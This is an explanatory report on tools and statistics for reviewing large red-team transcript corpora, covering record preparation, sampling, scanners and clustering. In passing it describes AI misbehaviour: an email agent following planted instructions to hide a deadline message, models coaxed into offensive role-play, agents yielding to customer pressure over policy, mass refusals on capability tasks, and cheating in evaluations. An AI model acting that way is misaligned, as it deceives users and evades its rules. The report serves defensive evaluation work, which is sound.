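# Tools for Reviewing Large Volumes of Red-Team Transcripts

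## What red-team transcripts are and why people cannot read them all

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking or provoking an AI system to find out how it fails. An attacker may argue a chatbot into a false claim, or hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools as well as answering) will later read. Each attempt leaves a transcript, which is a full record of the messages, tool calls, tool results and any reasoning the system recorded. All the transcripts under review make up the corpus. A failure is behaviour in a transcript that the reviewers' rules count as a breach or a fault, so the number of failures in a corpus depends on the rules as well as on the model. Analysts have to find those failures, but corpora have become too large for them to read in full. Between 2022 and 2025, the largest public exercises grew from tens of thousands of attempts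 to nearly two million.

### Attack by hand, by crowd and by machine

Specialists working by hand write attacks one at a time and read each reply as it comes. A few people can produce only a small number of transcripts this way, but they can find important weaknesses. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) report in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that staff at the AI company Anthropic informally attacked their own model and got it to produce offensive text by asking it to play a malevolent character. The 38,961 attacks they had paid crowdworkers to write did not reveal this weakness.

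A crowd of red-teamers can produce many varied transcripts. Its members may work for wages, as Anthropic's did, or compete for prizes. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, 2,244 people attacked language models over two and a half days. They chose among 21 challenges, listed in the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. One challenge was to extract a hidden credit card number, and another was to make a model get its arithmetic wrong.

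An automated attacker is a program, usually a language model itself, that writes an attack, examines the reply and tries again. According to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI built one to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. The technical paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), describes the method as self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes software from the security company Dreadnode that picks attacks, runs them and scores the replies after an operator types a goal in ordinary English. People who write attacks by hand see every reply at least once, but an automated campaign may finish without anyone having seen any of them.

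### What a transcript contains

Chat transcripts tend to be short. Conversations at DEF CON averaged 9.4 messages, counting both sides. One challenge asked players to make a model vouch for a landmark that does not exist. In a made-up example, a player asks when to visit Lake Orsel, which the player has just invented, and the model recommends late spring. The player asks how deep the lake is, and the model answers 41 metres. Besides those four messages, the record should include the model's name, its standing instructions, the time, and whether the player claimed a success. Such details are easily lost. The DEF CON text came from eight models but carried no vendor labels, a problem the event's analysts raise in the summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

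An agent transcript has more parts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into inputs (the task, the instructions and the available tools), execution (a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, receives the result and repeats) and outputs (the final answer and its grading). The loop may run for a handful of calls or thousands of steps.

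*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. The assistant calls its mail tool, which returns the inbox, including a marketing email in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The assistant follows them, marking a message about a critical deadline as read and leaving it out of its summary. The summary looks normal, so a reviewer who skims only final answers will miss the failure, which is in a tool call in the middle of the record. Users could check the tool history, but Dziemian and colleagues judge that its length makes this "prohibitively difficult" in practice. A single agent run can fill 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

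### Anthropic's crowd study of 2022

Ganguli and colleagues ran into most of the difficulties of large-scale review early, with a corpus that is small by current standards. They hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to "make the AI behave badly" in open-ended conversation. Each worker first wrote a short description of the planned attack. At every turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to catch a bad reply, and the choices became training data for a preference model that scores replies for harmlessness. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a task of five conversations, and a worker could finish at least two tasks an hour.

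Paying workers by the task affected what they wrote. Some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, with each term starting with a different letter. About 50 people wrote about 80% of the attacks, so a random sample of such a corpus will mostly reflect the habits of a few dozen people.

Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The ratings clustered at both ends of the scale, and workers reported success about 35% of the time. As a second measure, the researchers ran the preference model over every reply and kept each conversation's worst score. The two measures agreed on average, but scores varied widely among conversations with the same self-rating.

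To test whether other people would have given the same ratings, the researchers had three reviewers rate 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts, half from each of two large models. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa was 0.32 across the original attacker and the three reviewers. Reducing the scale to success or no success, split at 3, raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's rating raised it to 0.55. The researchers call this agreement poor to fair. They had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, which must account for some of the disagreement. They also doubted whether crowdworkers knew enough about chemistry or weapons to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

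The reviewers also tagged each transcript with up to two of 20 topics. The researchers had drawn up the list partly from the 100 most harmful conversations, and reviewers often chose "Other", which suggests that the list did not cover the full range of topics in the transcripts. This second reading covered only about 3% of the corpus.

To see the rest, the researchers plotted every transcript using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. They took the embeddings from inside their largest model, reduced them to two dimensions with an algorithm called UMAP, and coloured each point by the attacker's self-rating. They then looked through the clusters and named them by hand. Alongside expected groups, such as attempts to draw out offensive language, they found a small cluster of subtle requests for misinformation and another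 about animal abuse. Another cluster contained 916 attempts to extract personal data. The researchers wrote a pattern search for details such as addresses and identity numbers, checked a sample of the matches by hand, and removed the matches before publishing the corpus, although the model had made up some of the addresses. The plot could show only attacks that someone had tried, so it included none on the model's ability to write code, because no worker had thought of one.

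### How the volume grew

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest that Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models. Dziemian and colleagues report on a later, smaller contest on the same platform, in which attackers had to cause damage and hide it.

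| Exercise | Attackers | Recorded attempts | Counted successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic crowd study, published 2022 | 324 crowdworkers | 38,961 attacks | about 35%, by the attackers' own rating | Ganguli and colleagues |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 attendees | 17,469 conversations | 2,702 | *Generative Red Team Challenge* |
| Agent contest, 2025 | almost 2,000 participants | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* |
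| Concealed-injection contest, published 2026 | 464 participants | 271,588 chats | 8,648 | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Dreadnode campaign, 2026 | one operator's software | 7,727 trials in 674 attacks | 401 full successes | Dheekonda and colleagues |

The rows use different units, so comparisons between them are rough. At six minutes per transcript, one full-time reader would need about 90 years to read the transcripts from the 2025 contest alone. The Dreadnode campaign, which targeted Meta's Llama Scout model, ran for about three hours at about 43 trials a minute. By December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 8.5 million red-teaming conversations.

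The count of successful attacks also misses some failures. Players in the concealed-injection contest submitted 67,634 attempts for judging, leaving roughly 200,000 chats unscored. DEF CON players submitted 6,384 of their 17,469 conversations. A player trying to elicit one target behaviour for a prize has little reason to report a different fault they find along the way.

### Why a success rate does not say what went wrong

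Organisations usually summarise a corpus by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that some evaluator judges successful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found the measure in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. They then applied eight evaluators, ranging from a search for refusal phrases to language models with written criteria, to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two evaluators disagreed about which model was weaker. All eight agreed on 928 replies, nearly all of them clearly unsuccessful attacks. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human annotator marked as successes. Only one person annotated the replies, so the count of 48 is open to dispute, but the spread among the evaluators does not depend on it.

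In Dreadnode's campaign, for example, Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%, but they class only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as full successes, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. The 85% matches their 573 "findings" as a share of all attacks. Of these findings, 421 are of medium severity or above, which equals the number of full and partial successes combined, and the other 152 are of low severity. The reported rate therefore seems to count 152 refusals as successes.

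Even if everyone agreed on the rate, it would not show how each result came about. This is the main argument Kirgis and colleagues make for log analysis, the systematic study of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs. They write about benchmarks, which usually record only a pass or a fail for each task. If one coding agent fails because of a small syntax error and another because it deleted an entire branch of the project, both score zero. Red-team results are recorded in the same way, so an email assistant that spots a planted instruction and one whose mail tool crashes both count as having resisted the attack.

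Their test case is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy. They used language models to read the logs of 13 agents, then checked by hand, and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy; eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. On average, agents completed 20.8% of the original 50 tasks in all five attempts, compared with 40.0% of the other 25. Dropping any set of tasks that most agents fail would raise the average, so the increase matters less than the errors, and another team had already found many of those independently.

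The logs also revealed differences between agents with similar scores, including one that a red team would want to know about first. In 13 of the valid tasks, the simulated customer presses for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in, although their benchmark scores were roughly equal.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not make log reading unnecessary, because agents keep finding shortcuts no designer foresaw. They also argue that outcomes alone are not enough, because a test is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success reached by a dangerous route is a poor predictor. The hardest objection they address is that nobody can read so many logs, so language models must do it, and the models' own errors would then need review. They reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a log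 is far easier than carrying out the task. That is plausible, and in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation describes using such tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its own evaluations. Still, the evaluators that Wan and colleagues compared disagreed on most of the cases that mattered, even though they had only single replies to classify.

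### An invented corpus, and the terms for measuring a search

From here on, this report uses a worked example with an invented corpus and invented figures. The corpus holds 20,000 transcripts, and each takes six minutes to read, so reading them all would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a year of work. A particular failure occurs in 200 of them, though the analysts do not know this at the start. The base rate, or the share of transcripts that contain the failure, is therefore 1%. Somebody reading at random would find about one failure every ten hours. Given how poorly reviewers agreed in 2022, the analysts might want two readers for each transcript, which would double the reading time.

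The obvious help is a scanner, which is any automatic detector, from a keyword search to a language model applying written criteria. Its mark on a transcript is a flag. Say that a scanner flags 300 transcripts in the invented corpus and that 150 of them really contain a failure. Three measures describe how well it did:

- Recall is the share of real failures that it finds: 150 of 200, or 75%.
- Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain a failure: 150 of 300, or 50%.
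- The false positive rate is the share of failure-free transcripts that it wrongly flags: 150 of 19,800, or just under 0.8%.

Half the flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is below 1%, because transcripts without failures outnumber those with failures by 99 to 1. The analysts can measure precision by reading the 300 flagged transcripts, which takes 30 hours. Recall is much harder to measure, because the 50 missed failures are somewhere among 19,700 transcripts that nobody has opened.

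The analysts first prepare the records and read a sample. They then group the transcripts to find kinds of failure that nobody has named yet, and scan for the kinds they can already describe. Next, they rank the transcripts for review, read and judge the highest-ranked ones, sometimes with an automated verdict beside the text, and label what they find. Finally, they have to decide when to stop reviewing.

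## Preparing the records and choosing a first sample to read

One red-teaming project may produce chats from a public website, runs of an automated attacker and logs from two or three kinds of agent. Before searching or counting these records, analysts need to put them in a common format and find out which are broken, which contain private details and which are copies. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend building an orderly database, then reading some transcripts by hand before automating anything. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

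### Putting every record into one format

Different programs may save the same tool call as a structured object, a line of dialogue or an entry in an execution log. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) describes a simple way to convert each run into an ordered list of components, each with a role (such as system, user, assistant or tool) and its content as text. Analysts seldom have to write all the conversion code themselves. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, an open-source program for analysing transcripts, imports records from Claude Code, LangSmith, W&B Weave and several other systems.

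Conversion can lose information that reviewers need later. Reviewers have to see a rule to decide whether an agent broke it, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions come from the test, the software around the model and the model's provider. By default, Inspect Scout leaves out system messages (the standing instructions) when it turns a transcript into text for a language model to check.

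Some activity never gets into the records. For its *Hugging Face incident report* (2026), the AI-testing organisation METR had about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to a message board, but it still lacked records of a small part of the activity.

### Removing broken runs and personal data

Dubois and colleagues discard empty and incomplete runs, then check that every combination of model and test has the same number of runs left. A run that crashed before the model replied has no evidence of how the model behaves. But in red-teaming, an incomplete run may contain a failure. For example, an agent can send a private file to an attacker and then run out of tokens. It is safer to record why each run ended and drop only those in which the model did nothing. Meridian Labs' *Database Schema*, which lists Inspect Scout's standard fields, has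 one field for an error that stopped the run and another for a limit that stopped it.

Removing personal data can also destroy evidence. If the failure under review is a leaked home address, deleting the address hides the leak. Analysts can instead replace each address with its own label, use that label wherever the address recurs, and let only a few people open the originals. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a similar combination of anonymised records and restricted access for outside evaluators.

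### Merging near-duplicate attacks

Attackers reuse their own prompts and each other's. *SoK* (2026) describes a collection of 868,374 prompt-injection records, of which 48.8% were exact duplicates. The compilers then separated reusable templates from the instructions inserted into them, which left 63,529 distinct templates.

A search for exact copies misses texts that differ by small edits. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) worked with 563,349 attack records from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to talk each other's AI guards into granting access to a bank account. Ignoring capitalization and extra spaces reduced the records to 271,378 distinct texts. The researchers then split each text into all its overlapping five-character fragments and compared the resulting sets using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of fragments two texts share divided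 by the number that occur in either. Two texts that share 80 fragments and contain 120 different fragments between them score 0.67.

They took the texts in order of first appearance. Each text joined the family whose founding text it most resembled if the similarity score was at least 0.6, and otherwise started a new family. This produced 121,226 families, the largest with 1,667 texts. A research assistant who did not know the purpose of the study then checked 130 pairs from within families. All read as edited copies, and 98% used the same attack technique. The research assistant also checked 30 pairs that the 0.6 threshold had separated but a threshold of 0.5 would have joined. All of these also read as edited copies, but only 73% shared a technique. The 0.6 threshold therefore separates some copies, but lowering it would put more texts with different techniques in the same family.

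Copies of the same attack can have different results. One Tensor Trust text, which told the guard that it was a "sentient door", reached 302 players and broke the defences of 61%. An analyst who kept one record and deleted the rest could easily conclude that the attack always worked or never did. It is better to keep every transcript, label each by attack family, and then read a few from each family, including successes and failures.

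Family labels do not determine how much weight to give a persistent attacker. In the concealed-injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates only where the model and target behaviour were also the same. They found five attack templates that worked across models and scenarios with little rewording, and four of these templates each came from a single participant. They also noted that some participants might use one strategy repeatedly, but they could not decide how to correct for this and left the data unchanged.

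### Details worth keeping with each transcript

Analysts can only filter or compare transcripts by details that someone has saved. Meridian Labs' standard fields include the model and its settings, the repeat number, the score, the running time and the original source. Transluce, which makes the transcript-analysis platform Docent, also suggests saving the model checkpoint (the exact saved version), the software around it, and the difficulty and category of the task. Both lists suit ordinary evaluations, but a red-team corpus also needs details about the attack.

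| Detail | What analysts can find out with it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether a failure began with an update |
| Attack method and family | Whether 50 failures come from 50 weaknesses or one |
| Attacker, under a code name | Whether one person's habits dominate the corpus |
| Target harm | Which harms few people tried to cause |
| Outcome, and who or what judged it | Whether a change in the success rate came from a change of judge |
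| Errors and limits | Whether the model resisted or its tools stopped working |

Kirgis and colleagues would also keep the material the judge saw, the criteria it applied and its decision, because judges make mistakes too. Error messages are also worth keeping. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour by agents, in which researchers discovered late that error messages had shown the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". The model could have inferred from this that it was being tested.

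### Choosing what counts as one case

UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes functions that turn logs into tables with one row per evaluation, attempt, message or event. The choice of row affects which failures reviewers can see. For example, the email attack from the concealed-injection contest, in which an assistant hid an urgent message from its user, looks different in each kind of table.

| Unit | What a reviewer sees in the email attack | What this unit hides |
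|---|---|---|
| Message | A normal-looking summary | Harm done through tools |
| Action | A routine call that marks an email as read | Whether the user wanted it |
| Conversation | The request, the planted instruction, the call and the misleading summary | How many attempts it took, and harm spread over several sessions |
| Campaign by one attacker | Many versions of the planted instruction, and which ones worked | Single faults in a long record, especially ones the attacker was not seeking |

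Whole conversations are usually the best unit for a first reading because they contain both the request and the response, but they don't show harm that builds up across sessions. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks a model to click a button on a website, which could be a test of the site or part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. *Magnet* (2026) reports the same difficulty with harmful projects that a user splits into innocent-looking tasks. Giving each attacker a code name lets analysts group that attacker's sessions.

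A single conversation can be hard to define when agents are involved. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined a research task in which the main agent delegated work to other agents 79 times. These sub-agents accounted for 89% of the run's 13 million tokens, so a reviewer who followed only the main agent would have missed most of the work. Reading the instructions given to a sub-agent can't replace reading its own record, because it may not have followed them.

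Pilditch and colleagues also warn that the unit is one of several choices that each look reasonable but together can make a finding impossible to reproduce. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the choice of unit changes the success rate fourfold. The 8,648 successful attacks are 3.2% of all chats but 12.8% of the attempts that participants submitted for judging. Analysts should write down the unit before they start counting.

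### What simple counts showed in 2025

Once the records are in order, counting can reveal serious problems before anyone uses a language model to read them. In 2025, UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* described a case study of 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent had to find a hidden string, the flag, by investigating or breaking into a practice system. It could run code, use two tools for taking programs apart, and submit unlimited guesses. An attempt ended when the agent found the flag, filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. The institute was testing ability rather than attacking the models, but the transcripts have the same parts as those of a red-teamed agent.

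The team first read a selection of failed attempts from ten tasks, then measured the full set. Most transcripts contained between 100 and 800 messages, and those under 100 tended to be successes. But about 30% of the transcripts from a model the team called B4 were roughly 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were refusals, typically entered into the tool for submitting flags. B4 used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate included these refusals as failures of skill, so it was not a measure of what B4 could do.

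Other counts exposed different faults:

- **Tool calls.** The team had told the agents to work through tools, but three models called one in fewer than 75% of their messages.
- **Message length.** Three models wrote commentary with a median length of nearly 1,000 characters, against 100 or less for the others. On tasks that no model solved, their long messages became more common as time went on and coincided with gaps in tool use, which suggested that the models were giving up. One such message began "My dearest friend".
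- **Reasoning.** Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the team had set it to high.
- **Fixed phrases.** A search for "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" matched 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from another model, B5. A notice about the developer's usage policy appeared in 31% of B5's.

Counts like these showed the team where to look, but someone still had to read B4's long transcripts to learn why they were long. The team also learned what to count by reading, since they noticed the rambling farewells before they measured message length. Phrase searches can also miss relevant transcripts. Dubois and colleagues found that models refuse in too many different ways for a keyword list to catch, so they built a language-model scanner instead.

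UK AISI also needed a model, GPT-4.1, to detect agents that stopped trying without openly refusing. On ten unsolved tasks, three models declared the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do in 20–60% of their messages. The team spot-checked these results but did not measure their accuracy. It also regretted not choosing transcripts for manual review with a sampling procedure that could put bounds on how common a problem was.

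### How much a random sample can find

In a random sample, every transcript has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample is a fair but rough estimate of the share in the corpus. Meridian Labs' *Transcript API* makes it easy to draw one, with functions to filter a collection, shuffle it and limit its size. The shuffle is essential because the first 100 records in a database may all come from one model or one afternoon.

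After preparing the invented corpus of 20,000 transcripts, 200 of which contain a particular failure, the analysts read *n* transcripts at random. Each failure has a chance of 1 − *n*/20,000 of remaining unread, so the chance of missing all of them is close to (1 − *n*/20,000) raised to the power of the number of failures. With 100 reads and 200 failures, that is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of reading at least one. The last column of this table shows the same calculation for a rarer type of failure, also invented, with only 10 instances.

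| Transcripts read | Hours at six minutes each | Chance of reading at least one of 200 | Chance of reading at least one of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 63% | 5% |
| 300 | 30 | 95% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 100 | over 99.9% | 40% |
| 5,200 | 520 | almost certain | 95% |

Finding no failures in a sample of 100 is thus weak evidence of safety. Even if the corpus contained 200 failures, more than a third of samples that size would include none. One person would need about three months to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure of the rarer type. These figures also assume that readers recognise every failure they see.

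### Looking where failures are likely

In purposive sampling, analysts choose transcripts that show signs of a possible problem. Dubois and colleagues list such signs, drawn mainly from capability tests, and most of them also apply to red-teaming.

- **Length.** Behaviour may differ between short and long transcripts, so the sample should include both.
- **Score.** Analysts should read some transcripts from every outcome, including borderline cases. Dziemian and colleagues' judge scored replies from 0 to 10 and required more than 7, a threshold they took from earlier contests without testing it on the new data. Replies just above and below such a line are good candidates.
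- **Variation across repeats.** If the same attack works in five attempts out of ten, comparing the two groups may show what made the difference.
- **Errors and limits.** A tool error or an exhausted token budget can pass for resistance to an attack.
- **Suspiciously short successes.** In a test of ability, these suggest that the agent found a shortcut. In red-teaming, an attack that succeeds at once may have exposed a serious weakness or fooled the judge.

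They also advise reading a larger share of rare but serious categories, such as mental health crises that make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations. Suppose that in the invented corpus, attackers sought help with weapons in 400 of the 20,000 transcripts, and that all 10 instances of the rarer failure are among those 400. If the analysts read 100 of the 400, they have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance. They would have to read 5,200 transcripts chosen at random from the whole corpus to have the same chance. They can focus on one group like this only if someone recorded the target harm, and they will miss any instance outside the group they chose.

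A purposive sample gives a distorted picture of the whole corpus unless analysts correct for how they drew it. In the weapons group, 2.5% of transcripts contain the failure, and applying that rate to all 20,000 would predict 500 instances when there are only 10. Analysts can make the correction if they record each transcript's chance of selection. That chance was one in four in the weapons group, so each failure found there represents about four. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers 6,864 agent runs, also records selection probabilities. For each combination of model and surrounding software, its sample contains 20 runs with full marks and 60 without, spread across score bands and types of task.

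Dubois and colleagues suggest saving time by reading only the beginning and end of some transcripts, or about five turns on either side of a suspicious moment. Reading only the beginning and end would miss the email attack. For agents with tools, starting from the tool calls makes more sense.

If the analysts had ten hours for the invented corpus, they could read 50 transcripts picked at random and 50 chosen for their warning signs, keeping a separate tally for each group. They would learn what normal behaviour looks like, catch mistakes in the preparation, and collect examples of common failures to help them write definitions. They could also prove that a failure exists. Kirgis and colleagues note that a handful of confirmed incidents may be enough for a safety analysis. For example, if a coding agent has deleted a database, the people running it need to know, even if nobody can say how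 often this happens.

Sampling is the wrong method when the task is to trace everything an agent did. During one test, an agent submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project, and UK AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading. The analysts of the invented corpus cannot be that thorough. In their first 100 reads, they will probably miss a failure that occurs 10 times in the corpus unless they already suspect where it is, and the database may have no field to filter by for failures that nobody has thought of.

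## Finding unnamed failures with clusters and maps

To filter or search a corpus, analysts need some idea of what to look for. To find failures nobody has imagined, they can have a program group similar transcripts into clusters, then read a few from each and look for clusters they did not expect. In introducing Clio, its tool for studying how people use its Claude models, Anthropic says that evaluations and red-teaming depend on knowing what to look for in advance, while clustering starts from the records. A red team can use both approaches because it chose the attacks but not how the model would respond.

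### From transcripts to named groups

Most clustering tools follow the same steps, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out for ordinary conversations:

1. A language model summarises each conversation by answering a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into an embedding.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the summaries whose embeddings lie close together.
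4. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and description.
5. The program arranges the clusters in a hierarchy and flattens the embeddings into a two-dimensional map, or projection. Analysts can colour the map by another property, such as the share of refusals.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running 100,000 conversations through these steps costs $48.81. To test the method, they generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics, and Clio sorted them into the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can recover topics, but kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to recover. Clio did help Anthropic find a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines. Reviewers reading single conversations could not have seen this abuse because it was coordinated across accounts.

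### Why the summary comes first

Clusters made from embeddings of raw transcript text tend to follow the subject matter. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a report on a system for analysing agent logs, shows this with 87,140 steps from four agents checking security warnings in code. Clustering the embeddings divided the steps by what the code was about, such as database queries, redirects or container settings. Sorting the steps with text patterns, such as tool names and stock phrases, divided them by what the agent was doing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error.

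Subject clusters can show which topics agents handle badly. All four agents judged warnings about network security correctly only about a quarter of the time, but were almost always right about third-party code. But an analyst looking for odd behaviour would find it scattered across every subject. In a red-team corpus, a model that gives in whenever someone claims to be its developer might do so in chats about medicine, weapons and tax, and raw embeddings would probably separate these chats by subject.

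*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) deals with this by removing the subject matter before embedding. The tool splits each agent run into actions (single tool calls), and a language model describes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The prompt tells the model to leave out file and library names and to note when an action failed. Two agents that read a few lines of code in different projects should then get nearly the same summary. The researchers refined the prompt on 19 hand-picked actions, none of which involved cheating.

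Clusters cannot reflect anything left out of the summary or excerpt they are built from. *WILDVIS* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) embeds only the first user message of each chat, because embedding whole conversations gave less intuitive clusters. Two chats with the same first message therefore share a position on its map, even if the model refused one request and complied with the other. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a language model describes the earliest clear mistake in each failed run, and people then group the descriptions. A later mistake in the same run goes unrecorded, even if it is worse.

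The email attack from the concealed-injection contest would be hard to summarise well, because a model might describe the harmful action as "marked a message as read, to tidy the inbox". A useful summary would have to say that the user never asked for this, and a model that can write such a summary has already partly detected the failure.

Red-team transcripts also contain instructions that attackers wrote to take control of a language model, and these could affect the summariser, which is itself a language model. Zhong and colleagues' prompt ends by telling the summariser to ignore any instructions in the material, but they tested the prompt on coding logs, where such instructions are less common. Analysts should compare a sample of summaries with the original transcripts before they rely on the clusters.

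### Three ways to form clusters

Analysts commonly use one of three algorithms, and each deals with rare items differently.

| Method | How it forms clusters | Where a rare failure may end up |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | The analyst chooses a number of clusters. The program places that many centres, assigns every item to the nearest, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats. | Inside the nearest large cluster |
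| Hierarchical (Ward's method) | Every item starts alone. The program keeps merging the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters, until it reaches the number the analyst wants. | In a small branch that a later merge absorbs |
| HDBSCAN | The program finds regions where items lie close together and leaves the rest unassigned. The analyst sets the smallest group that counts as a cluster. | Among the unassigned outliers |

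The same clustering settings can work well on one set of records and badly on another. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) applied k-means with two clusters to failed runs by coding agents, grouping them by their sequence of actions instead of their text. In one set of 1,666 failures, the clusters separated agents stuck in an editing loop from agents that submitted an answer too early. In another set of 123, k-means put 122 runs in one cluster and one in the other.

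Suppose the analysts of the invented corpus use k-means to sort their 20,000 transcripts into 100 clusters, an average of 200 per cluster. The more common failure, with 200 instances, could fill a cluster of its own if the summaries describe it well. The rarer one has only 10 instances. If all 10 fell in one average-sized cluster, they would make up 5% of it, and a reader who opened eight of its transcripts at random would have about a 34% chance of seeing the failure.

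HDBSCAN might leave 3,000 of the 20,000 transcripts unassigned, including all 10 instances of the rarer failure. The failure would then be almost seven times as common among these outliers as in the whole corpus, so they deserve a sample of their own rather than being dismissed as noise. The analysts would have a 95% chance of finding an instance after reading about 780 randomly chosen outliers, compared with 5,200 transcripts from the full corpus. Reading the 780 would still take 78 hours.

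Privacy rules can remove rare failures from the results. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, so that its summaries do not identify anyone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. Such a rule makes sense for customers' private conversations, but in a red-team corpus it would delete small clusters that may be the most interesting. Analysts can protect attackers' identities with code names instead.

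### How a name can hide what is in a cluster

Most people will see a cluster's name before any of its transcripts, and many will read only the name. In Taxi's simplest mode, a language model names each cluster from a few items near its centre, without seeing the other clusters, so the name describes typical members. If 190 transcripts show a model declining to give medical advice and 10 show it inventing a dosage, the name will probably describe the refusals.

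*OmicsBench* (2026) groups the failures of agents doing biology research, and a model names each cluster after reading eight descriptions from its center and three from its boundary. In Dar's more careful method, an AI agent reads central, outlying and varied examples of each cluster and splits the cluster if the outlying ones show a different activity. The agent also merges clusters that share a theme, and names them only after it has settled which items belong together.

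A stricter approach is to test each group's description. *ProbeAgent* (2026) has a language model describe each group of failures, then uses a language model to check the description against every member and the 15 most similar failures outside the group. The group stays unresolved unless the description fits all the members and none of the outsiders. The check can still make mistakes, but analysts at least know that someone needs to read the unresolved groups.

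Human labellers have trouble with behaviour too. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) combined samples from Anthropic's crowd study, the DEF CON event, its own red-teaming exercise and real conversations that users had reported as undesirable, then divided the almost 15,000 dialogues into 20 clusters. Two reviewers named each cluster independently. Most of the names are topics, such as "Racism" and "Math". The only two that mainly describe what the model did, "Refusal, AI training" and "Punting/ Unable To Respond", belong to the two clusters on which the reviewers disagreed. Another cluster's name covers advice, script editing and sexual content, so someone looking for sexual material might easily go to a different cluster and miss it.

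### How maps mislead

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues used a map to find unexpected attacks, and many later tools include one. Most use t-SNE or UMAP, algorithms designed to keep each item's close neighbours close when they flatten the data. An embedding may have thousands of dimensions, so any flat map distorts the data in some way.

For each item, t-SNE converts distances into probabilities that the other items are its neighbours. It then moves the points on the map until the probabilities calculated from their map distances match the original ones as closely as possible. Because it sets the distance scale separately for every item, a tight cluster and a loose one can look equally large and dense. An analyst therefore cannot conclude from a compact patch that the transcripts in it are nearly identical.

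The gaps between clusters on a t-SNE map can mislead too. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses the fact that adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the possible t-SNE maps unchanged. Suppose items in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and items in different clusters are 3 units apart. Adding 99 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, gives 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and about 10.4. All the items are now almost equally far apart, but t-SNE can still draw the same map of two clearly separate groups.

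Their results on outliers matter more for finding rare failures. They prove that t-SNE cannot show one point as far away from all the others, however unusual it is, and in their experiments distant outliers often landed inside ordinary clusters. An analyst who searches the edge of a map for strange transcripts may therefore miss them. They also made two clear clusters disappear from a map by adding one carefully placed point.

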